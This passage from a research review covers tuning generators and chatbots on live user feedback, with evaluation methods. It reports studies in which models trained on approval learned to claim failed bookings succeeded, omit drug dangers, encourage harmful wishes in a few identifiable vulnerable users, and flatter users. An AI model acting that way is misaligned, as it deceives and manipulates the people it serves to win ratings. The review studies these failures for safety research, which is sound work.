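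*Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* criticises the related practice of "preference purification", which treats inconsistent choices as errors around a hidden true preference. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to a user's contradictory choices is a simple form of this. Even leading critics of the standard theory may slip into it. Sugden, an economist, recounts corresponding with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had rejected the discovery hypothesis but later endorsed policies meant to help people follow their "true" preferences. They debated whether Kahneman could consistently do both.

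The dispute is partly about what "constructed" means. *Values and preferences*, a review, points out that if the word just means context-sensitive, then all preferences are constructed. *The Synthesis of Preference* responds to a 2008 critique by Simonson, who argued that people also have inherent preferences, and it recommends studying both kinds. That seems right for generators too. The woman who wants a picture of her childhood harbour can compare candidates with her memory, so her answers should lead to roughly the same picture in whatever order she sees them. The designer has no such memory of the right logo, so the order may matter a good deal.

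### Whose reward counts?

If a user's taste changes, someone has to decide which taste the generator should satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. They turn the problem into mathematics by adding the person's state of mind, θ, to a standard model of decisions. Each action a changes both the situation s and the person:

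T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability of moving to situation s′ and state of mind θ′.

The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) depends on the person's state of mind θ, so the same logo can be good under one state of mind and bad under another. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best under every state of mind the person could reach.

The designer's case is ambiguous in this sense. Suppose that with a minimal taste she would rate a minimal logo 6 and an ornate one 2, and with an ornate taste she would rate them 3 and 9. Suppose also that seeing one ornate logo permanently changes her taste from minimal to ornate, and that without the system she would keep her minimal taste and keep using minimal logos.

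Over ten rounds, minimal logos earn 60 points, while ornate logos earn 83, with 2 for the first and 9 for each of the rest. A system that adds up her satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert her to ornate logos. Carroll and colleagues prove this result more generally for problems with two states of mind. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, influencing the person becomes the best strategy once the system plans far enough ahead. In the logo example, three rounds are enough.

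They compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. The table applies each of them to the designer.

| Objective | Judges each logo by | Draws for the designer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | her taste at that moment | ornate | rewards moving her to a taste that is easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | her taste at the end | ornate | ignores every earlier objection |
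| Initial reward | her taste at the start | minimal | holds her to a taste she may outgrow |
| Natural shifts | the taste she would have had without the system | minimal | gives up on helping her improve it |
| Constrained real-time | her current taste, with no influence on it allowed | minimal | may allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | her current taste, for the next logo only | minimal | misses influence with delayed costs |
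| Privileged reward | one taste that the developer considers correct | either | the developer has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | every taste she could reach | minimal | often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD, the team's proposal, allows the system to act only if every possible self would be at least as well off as without the system. Among the options that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without making another worse off. Here the self with minimal taste loses 4 points for every ornate logo, so ParetoUD rules out all ornate logos.

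Under two of the eight objectives, the model converts the designer to ornate logos. Under five it never shows her one, and under the last the decision is left to the developer. Whether the five cautious objectives protect her or keep her from something she had always wanted depends on whether seeing ornate logos would manipulate her or reveal an existing preference. Her rewards are numerically identical in both cases, so a better estimate of them would not settle the question. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where a different story about the same mathematics can turn objectionable influence into welcome influence.

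Ignoring later tastes doesn't reliably prevent influence either. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is unhappy. Retraining the reward model might not help if the system has already changed someone, because that person may sincerely ask to stay as they are.

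Carroll and colleagues compare tuning on a pre-learned reward model to the initial-reward objective, and training recommender systems on clicks to the real-time objective. HERO and DeepMind's live system score each output separately, which is closest to the myopic objective. A short horizon rules out slow persuasion, but it also leaves out harm that appears later. Clickbait, for example, raises satisfaction now but erodes the user's trust later.

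The analysis assumes that the developer knows every possible taste and what would cause it, so real systems face a harder problem. But its examples are tiny and show only that each objective can fail. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### What happened when models trained on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on approval leads to harmful influence in practice. The team used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. In each round, this model talked to simulated users, another language model gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, and the team tuned the Llama model on that feedback. The conversations covered therapy, bookings, political questions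 and advice about risky choices.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the errors and disliked hearing about them. In the advice conversations, users were undecided about something like trying a drug for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, because users who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. This setting comes closest to influence in Carroll's sense, since the chatbot changed what users decided to do. The team had built these good experiences into the simulation and called them unrealistic.

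In a more worrying test, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user).

Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

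Williams and colleagues argue that paid labellers are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A system that adapts to one user does have that information. However, the experiment used only simulated users, which were designed to reward harm. It shows what a model can learn from bad feedback, but provides little evidence of how often real users give such feedback.

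In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

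The tests before release had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update. In an earlier statement, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

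OpenAI didn't publish a test of each change on its own, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. But the trial had the same weakness as the training signal, since both measured whether users liked the answers. OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when such trials have good results.

### Later evidence from real users

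Carroll's argument depends on outputs being able to change what real people want, and on people approving of the outputs that do so. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested both in experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This is the best evidence here that users' approval can reward a model for influencing them, because the researchers assigned the chatbot's behaviour and real people gave the ratings. The study also found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did.

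Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns in ordinary use. They used an automated system that protects privacy to check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The most common kind of severe case, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

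In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Ratings were well below average when people acted on Claude's words in ways that went against their values, as when someone sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". Ratings were above average when people adopted false beliefs, probably because they didn't notice that the beliefs were false. User feedback can therefore correct influence that people regret within the conversation, but it may reinforce influence they never recognise. Because people chose whether to leave a rating and the answers they saw weren't randomised, the figures don't show that risky answers caused the higher approval.

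### Does a fixed reward model avoid flattery?

A developer who freezes the reward model and ignores users' ratings will still reward flattery if the model's labellers liked being agreed with, or liked seeing others agreed with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses got the higher average score.

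Tuning amplifies any difference between the reward model's scores for agreement and correction. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing response 0.5 higher than every correction. After tuning with λ = 0.25, the model agrees 76% of the time. If corrections score 0.5 higher instead, agreement falls to 5%. Shapira and colleagues tested a related method, picking the highest-scoring of several responses. As the number of candidates increased, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others.

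They also derive the smallest correction that prevents the increase, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 brings agreement back to 30%. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims, and they haven't yet tested their version in training.

Freezing the reward model stops the system from learning new forms of flattery from each user, but it doesn't remove existing ones. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as always happens with live feedback, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. If the conjecture holds, it is a reason to keep some judgements from other people even when a system adapts to one user. Sharma and colleagues found that selecting answers scored highly by a standard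 reward model at Anthropic barely changed the rate of disempowering answers, so the bias isn't the same in every reward model or for every kind of influence.

### Letting old answers fade

When a user really changes her mind, the system should stop relying on her old answers. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) does this by modifying DPO to multiply the loss on each comparison by γ^(T−t−1), where T is the current time step, t is when the user made the choice, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest choice counts fully, and older choices count progressively less.

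With equal weights, the designer's choices are tied between minimal and ornate logos. With γ = 0.8, her last five choices have a combined weight of 3.36 and her first five only 1.10, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them predicts that she will pick an ornate logo 75% of the time. But the system learns less from a user whose aims don't change. However many choices the user makes, the weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so a few careless clicks can outweigh hundreds of consistent older ones.

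Son and colleagues tested the method on stored comparisons with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They spread the comparisons over 100 time steps and changed the standard used to label them partway through. When the change came late and affected most comparisons, their method predicted current preferences up to 20% more accurately than ordinary DPO, which treats the outdated labels as noise. The two did equally well when the standard stayed the same. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped ordinary DPO. In a simpler simulation, a sliding window, which drops old comparisons, was about as accurate as their method but took longer to train.

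Their bound on the shortfall in reward when preferences drift shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, compared with n^(−1/2) in standard results for fixed preferences. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four.

Forgetting old feedback also favours the user's current preferences over earlier ones. Son and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare their method with Carroll's objectives, noting that they treat present preferences as the ones that matter. If the generator's outputs led the designer to want ornate logos, forgetting erases the evidence of what she wanted before.

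### Keeping notes and asking for corrections

A system can instead store preferences as written notes and revise them when they turn out to be wrong. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called PAHF. Before acting, PAHF looks up relevant notes and asks the user to clarify if the request is still ambiguous. If the user corrects it afterwards, it adds a note or rewrites an old one.

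In their example, Kate asks for her favourite drink and tells the agent that it is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, gets a Coke, and explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day the agent brings tea, but by now she wants coffee. Her correction on the second day suggests that an apparent change can be a stable preference that depends on context, a possibility the four explanations leave out. For example, the designer might want ornate logos for a brewery and minimal ones for a law firm. Giving old answers less weight over time would lose half of that rule, while a note can record both parts.

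Liang and colleagues tested the system in four phases. In the first, the agent started with no notes and learned each user's preferences from feedback. In the second, it faced new tasks without feedback. In the third, the team gave every user different preferences, and the agent could learn again from feedback. In the fourth, it had to meet the new preferences without feedback. In one set of tasks, 40 simulated users asked a household or office robot to fetch and place objects. In the other, 20 simulated shoppers accepted a product only if every feature suited them. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent did correctly in the second and fourth phases.

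| Method | Robot, before change | Robot, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections after acting only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF, both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the user's aims changed, the robot that only asked questions did worse than one with no memory. Its notes left it confident about the old aims, so it found nothing ambiguous in the requests and stopped asking. Corrections fixed this because the robot received them whether or not it was uncertain. Adding questions to corrections made little difference to the final score but prevented many mistakes early in learning.

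The theory gives the same division of labour. Suppose a user changes her preferences K times over T tasks, and a fraction a of the tasks is ambiguous. If the agent asks k questions about each ambiguous task, and each has m equally likely answers, its expected number of mistakes grows no faster than

K + a·T·m^(−k).

Ignoring constants, if the user's aims change twice over 100 tasks, 40 of them ambiguous, the agent makes 12 mistakes when it asks one question with four possible answers per ambiguous task, and 4.5 when it asks two. This assumes that the user corrects the first mistake after each change and that the agent updates the right note. Without corrections, the agent can keep making the same mistake after every change, so its errors grow with the number of tasks, T.

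Liang and colleagues replaced the simulated users' preferences between phases, and nothing the agent did could alter them. The experiment is therefore good evidence about real changes of mind, but it provides no evidence about the agent's influence on users. If a generator had nudged the designer toward ornate logos, she would sincerely correct its old note about her taste, and it would record her new taste as an improvement.

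## Measuring success without a fixed ground truth

A developer who tunes against a fixed reward model can report the final score. That score is enough to measure success if the reward is a correct count of cups, but if the reward is a model's estimate of what people like, the score shows only how highly that model rates the generator's outputs. In Shen's experiment with FLUX, three tuning methods raised the score while annotators' ratings fell.

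Scores are even harder to interpret with live feedback, because the reward model changes between rounds. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so pictures with an average reward of 3 in the first round may be as good as pictures with an average of 13 in the fifth. Developers can check the reward model by counting how often it agrees with choices they kept out of its training. But a reward model that does well on this check can still be a poor one to train against.

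### Accurate judges, worse stories

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether a more accurate reward model also trains a better generator. The reward models, which the paper calls judges, were language models that read two stories and wrote which was better. Some wrote only the verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

The team started with pairs of stories from Reddit, where votes showed which story readers preferred. They trained a judge with 32 billion parameters, called Gold, on 21,000 pairs. Gold agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs outside its training data, and the team then used its verdicts as the definition of quality. They relabelled almost 22,000 more pairs with Gold and trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

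Each small judge then supplied the feedback for tuning a story generator. The generator wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and the team applied the DPO loss to the pair. Over about 460 steps, they saved a set of stories every ten steps for Gold to compare.

The reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judge produced the generator with the higher peak rating from Gold. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight cases, the lead was too large to be explained by which pairs of stories Gold happened to compare. Each setting had only one training run, so a repeat could change some of the results.

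Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. A reasoning judge with four billion parameters agreed with Gold on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better generator.

One likely reason is that the accuracy test used stories by people, while the judge spent its working life on stories by a changing generator. It also matters which pairs a judge gets wrong. Suppose two judges each make ten mistakes in a hundred pairs. If one judge's mistakes are scattered, they partly cancel out. If the other always errs in favour of the same dramatic opening, the generator learns to write that opening. Raychev and colleagues show this with the DPO loss. Reversing the label on a pair changes the gradient by

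λ · ∇Δ, where Δ is how much tuning has raised the log-probability of the better story relative to the worse one.

This change varies in direction and size from pair to pair, but an accuracy figure counts every pair the same. The team suggests this may help explain the gap but did not measure how much it contributes.

In one run, a reasoning judge's rating of its generator rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while Gold's rating fell from 803 to 501. Only the directions of change can be compared, because the two ratings use different scales. A developer who saw just the judge's ratings would have kept training.

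These results all depend on Gold, a verdict-only judge from the same model family, Qwen3. Gold may share biases with the other verdict-only judges that have nothing to do with good writing. When the team had another, larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the verdict-only side in 42, close to chance. The result about stopping early is less open to this objection because both versions of that judge reasoned. The study gives good reason not to choose a reward model by accuracy alone, but little reason to think that readers would prefer the verdict-only judges' stories.

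### Who decided what was good?

The experiments on live feedback also needed someone or something to define success.

| Experiment | Source of feedback | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|
| SEIKO | hidden predictor, with noise added | the same predictor |
| DeepMind | simulated user | the same simulated user |
| HERO | a person | the same person |
| MultiBO | a person steering toward a chosen picture | 30 other people |

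To test SEIKO, Uehara and colleagues trained a predictor on a large set of measurements and hid it from the learner, which could only receive noisy readings from it. They could then score any output, give every method the same budget, and repeat the protein and molecule experiments ten times. This is a good way to test which method best optimises an unknown function.

A high score from the predictor in SEIKO's protein experiment doesn't show that the proteins would glow. The predictor and the generator learned from the same 33,637 protein sequences, so the predictor is probably least reliable on sequences unlike those. SEIKO's bonus favours outputs unlike the ones already measured. If SEIKO finds an unusual sequence that the predictor overrates, the experiment counts it as a success. The team acknowledges that using a trained predictor simplified the molecule experiment. The hidden function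 for pictures was the LAION aesthetics score, which did worse than guessing on Hong's test for visible defects.

DeepMind's simulated user scored the final responses to 1,000 prompts kept out of training, so a learner couldn't succeed by memorising answers. But if the simulator overrates long answers, the learner that starts producing them fastest gets the best result. Asghari and colleagues built the simulator on a much larger model than the learner so that its choices would be as complex as people's. However, the simulator draws each choice from the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learner's reward model also assumes, and real choices may not follow that formula.

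In HERO's experiments, the people who gave the feedback also judged the results. This is unavoidable when the target is private taste, but someone else could, and probably should, judge the results of a task such as drawing one blue rose in a vase. An evaluator who has spent an hour picking roses may have lowered her standards without noticing, or may recognise the style she trained. Each evaluator also judged only 64 pictures per method, so with a true success rate of 80%, chance alone could move one evaluator's result by about ten points in either direction.

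Rajagopalan and colleagues could use outside judges because the target was a stored picture that anyone could compare with the results. The 30 volunteers agreed fairly well, with a Kendall's W of 0.65 (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). Of the four designs, this one gives the most convincing evidence about reaching a specific picture. But a stored picture stays the same for all 50 rounds, whereas a memory of a childhood harbour may change, and someone choosing a logo has no target picture at all.

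### What a hidden function leaves out

A simulated user with a fixed reward r chooses output a over output b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), whatever came before. If a person is still working out what she wants, the probability is closer to

σ(rₕ(a) − rₕ(b)), where h is everything she has seen so far.

With a fixed r, the order of the questions doesn't affect the answers, and repeating a question many times averages out the noise. With rₕ, an early answer may describe something the user no longer wants, and every picture the system shows may affect her later answers.

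This difference can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose a designer asks for minimal logos. One system uses its first ten questions to show a wide range of styles, and another shows only minimal logos. If a simulated designer always prefers minimal logos, the second system does better because it uses no questions on other styles. If a real designer would love ornate logos once she saw good ones, the first system serves her better, but researchers who chose between the systems using the simulator would have rejected it.

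Simulated users also don't get bored or give up after the tenth bad picture. Programmers can add random slips or a chance of quitting, and they can change the simulator's preferences at a set time, as Liang and colleagues did when they tested PAHF. But they can add only the behaviour they think of. In Nahal's experiment, two of three chemists misread the question on the screen, which a programmer would probably not have thought to simulate.

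Simulators are still useful because they can supply 200,000 choices, which lets researchers repeat an experiment and see where a method fails. If a method can't learn the fixed taste of a simulated user that never tires, there's little point in trying it on people. A method that succeeds with a simulator is worth testing with people, and it would be a mistake to skip that test.

### Measures for live feedback

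The most useful single result is a curve of quality against the number of answers the user has given. DeepMind measures quality as the win rate over the untuned model. The curve shows whether a method improves quickly at first or only does well after thousands of answers. For someone who will answer 50 questions, only the part of the curve up to 50 answers matters.

The same curve gives the number of answers needed to reach a chosen quality q:

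N(q) = the smallest n for which Q(n) ≥ q.

Dividing one method's N(q) by another's gives the gain in efficiency, but the gain can vary a lot with q. Rearranging the formula that Asghari and colleagues fitted to their win rates gives

N(q) = a · (2(1 − q))^(−1/b).

Suppose a is 100 for two methods, while b is 0.25 for the better one and 0.125 for the other. To reach a win rate of 60%, the better method needs about 244 answers and the other about 596, a gain of 2.4. To reach 75%, they need 1,600 and 25,600, a gain of 16. Because the gain depends on the target win rate q, researchers should choose q before they see the curves, or report the gain at several values of q.

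Nobody can calculate a real user's regret, cumulative or simple, because that would require knowing the best possible generator, p*. But researchers can calculate the difference in cumulative regret between two methods, A and B:

regret of B − regret of A = Σₜ [J(pₜᴬ) − J(pₜᴮ)].

The unknown value J(p*) appears in both methods' regrets and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, so comparing them only requires scoring their outputs in every round on the same scale. Most of these experiments instead emphasise the end of training. For example, SEIKO's theorem bounds the average regret over all rounds, but the tables that compare it with other methods report the value of the final generator.

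Reporting the best round can be misleading too. The generator that ended at 501 in Gold's ratings had peaked at 803, and a developer without access to Gold couldn't have known when to stop. Across the eight matched comparisons, ratings fell from peak to finish by an average of 60 points with verdict-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. A fair figure is the quality when the method's own stopping rule would have ended training.

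Diversity needs a separate measure because a generator can raise its average score by repeating itself. Hiranaka and colleagues use one minus the average similarity between pairs of pictures:

D = 1 − [2 / (N(N − 1))] · Σ sim(i, j), summed over all pairs in a batch of N.

If three pictures have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, D is 0.2. HERO's pictures were slightly less diverse than the untuned generator's. Lower diversity isn't always a fault, since the pictures should converge if a woman wants one particular harbour. Losing variety early is worse, because nearly identical pictures leave her little to choose between.

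A laboratory may want variety even at the end, in case one family of candidates fails for a reason that nobody measured. The version of SEIKO that produced the brightest proteins also produced the least varied ones. Its proteins differed from one another by an average of 2.2 amino acid changes, compared with 2.5 for the fixed reward model.

Researchers should also measure diversity across prompts. In one of the runs by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's best generator began with the same line. A judge that compares two answers to one prompt at a time cannot detect this repetition.

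Transfer is improvement on prompts the user gave no feedback on. Uehara and colleagues tuned their image generator on prompts naming 50 animals and tested it on six others, including a snail and an octopus. A test of personal taste should also include prompts where the learned preference would be unwelcome, such as a beach scene for someone who wanted snowy mountains.

The number of answers is only a rough guide to user effort. A better estimate is

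time = answers × seconds per answer + waits × seconds per wait.

For HERO's task of drawing normal hands, 1,152 labels at five seconds each take 96 minutes. Tuning takes about 150 seconds a round if it updates only the last five denoising steps, and 595 seconds if it updates all 20, so the eight waits between nine rounds add 20 or 79 minutes. Rajagopalan and colleagues note that MultiBO's users also have to wait between rounds, but assume they will tolerate it. It would be better to record how long people spend and how many give up.

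When a user's aim changes, a simple measure of success is how many new answers a method needs to regain its earlier quality, judged by the new aim. This can be compared with how many the same method needs when it starts from scratch. If it needs 40 answers to recover but only 25 to learn the new aim from scratch, its memory of the old aim has made the user give 15 extra answers. The experiment also needs a group of users whose aims stay the same, because testing only after changes would favor methods that forget quickly, which perform badly when aims are stable.

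Researchers can't make a user really change her mind at a planned point in a study, but they can give her a new assignment halfway through, such as a logo for a law firm after one for a brewery. This tests how quickly the system adapts, but not whether the system's own pictures changed what she wanted.

### A fair comparison

Comparing live feedback with a fixed reward model requires at least five precautions:

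1. Give every method the same number of answers from the same source, and report how long they took.
2. Count every judgement that influenced the result, including those used to choose settings or decide which saved version of a generator to keep.
3. Have someone who gave no training feedback judge the outputs, in random order and without knowing which method produced them.
4. Include a fixed reward model trained on the same labels.
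5. Test with real users as well as simulated ones.

If the target exists only in one person's head, she has to judge the results herself, but the researchers can wait a few days and then show her the pictures from all the methods, mixed together and unlabeled. Independent judges can still check whatever doesn't depend on her taste, such as whether a picture has one rose or two.

The choice of fixed reward model also affects the comparison. Hiranaka and colleagues compared HERO with a generator tuned on PickScore, a reward model trained on 584,000 comparisons by other people. The PickScore-tuned generator succeeded on 37.5% of pictures of mountains seen from a train window, slightly fewer than the untuned generator. The team suggests this is because people generally prefer landscapes without a window. This result shows that general taste can be a poor substitute for a specific request, but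 not that feedback has to be live. To test that, someone would have to collect 512 labels on the original generator's pictures, train a reward model on them, freeze it, and tune against it.

Researchers can also train a new reward model on the labels that the live method collected, then tune a fresh copy of the original generator against it. If the fresh copy does as well as the live-tuned generator, the live method's advantage comes from the labels it gathered, and a developer can reuse them. Ye and Benton did something similar when they tuned fresh generators on reward models from different rounds.

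### Applying it to DeepMind's tenfold gain

DeepMind's experiment meets two of the five conditions. Asghari and colleagues compared their methods using equal numbers of choices from the same source, and they included a fixed reward model that could learn from the same number of choices.

The published count leaves out the simulator's judgements used to choose among saved generators. The team saved the fixed version's generator every 160 batches and kept the one with the best win rate on 1,000 test prompts. A run with 200,000 choices has 3,125 batches, so it produces about 20 saved generators and requires 20,000 extra judgements, as many as the exploring version needed for its entire training.

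Counting these judgements would slightly favour the exploring version, but the team also developed every method by trial and error and set aside the same 1,000 prompts for choosing settings. If, for illustration, each method took 20 trials on all the prompts, the totals would be 240,000 and 40,000, and the gain would shrink from tenfold to sixfold. A developer who reuses the published settings would not have to repeat these trials, but one who has to find settings for a new kind of user would need to run new ones.

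The size of the gain also depends on the threshold. The team measured the tenfold gain at the win rate that the fixed version reached with all 200,000 choices. In their curves, the gain grows with the number of choices, so this is the most favourable point they could have measured. The gain would be smaller for a modest improvement over the original model.

The experiment fails the remaining two conditions, because the same simulator provided the training feedback and the evaluation, and no people took part. Part of this could be fixed by having people compare two of the generators on the 1,000 evaluation prompts: the exploring version with 20,000 choices and the fixed version with 200,000, which the simulator rated about equally good. One choice per prompt would give a result accurate to within about three percentage points, and would take about 17 hours at a minute per choice. If people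 preferred the fixed version, at least some of the tenfold gain would come from learning the simulator's peculiarities.

Using people instead of the simulator during training as well would take 220,000 choices, or about 3,700 hours at the same speed. Fifty people could do that in about two working weeks. The result would reflect their average taste, so showing that a generator can adapt to one person would still require separate tests in which each user trains her own.
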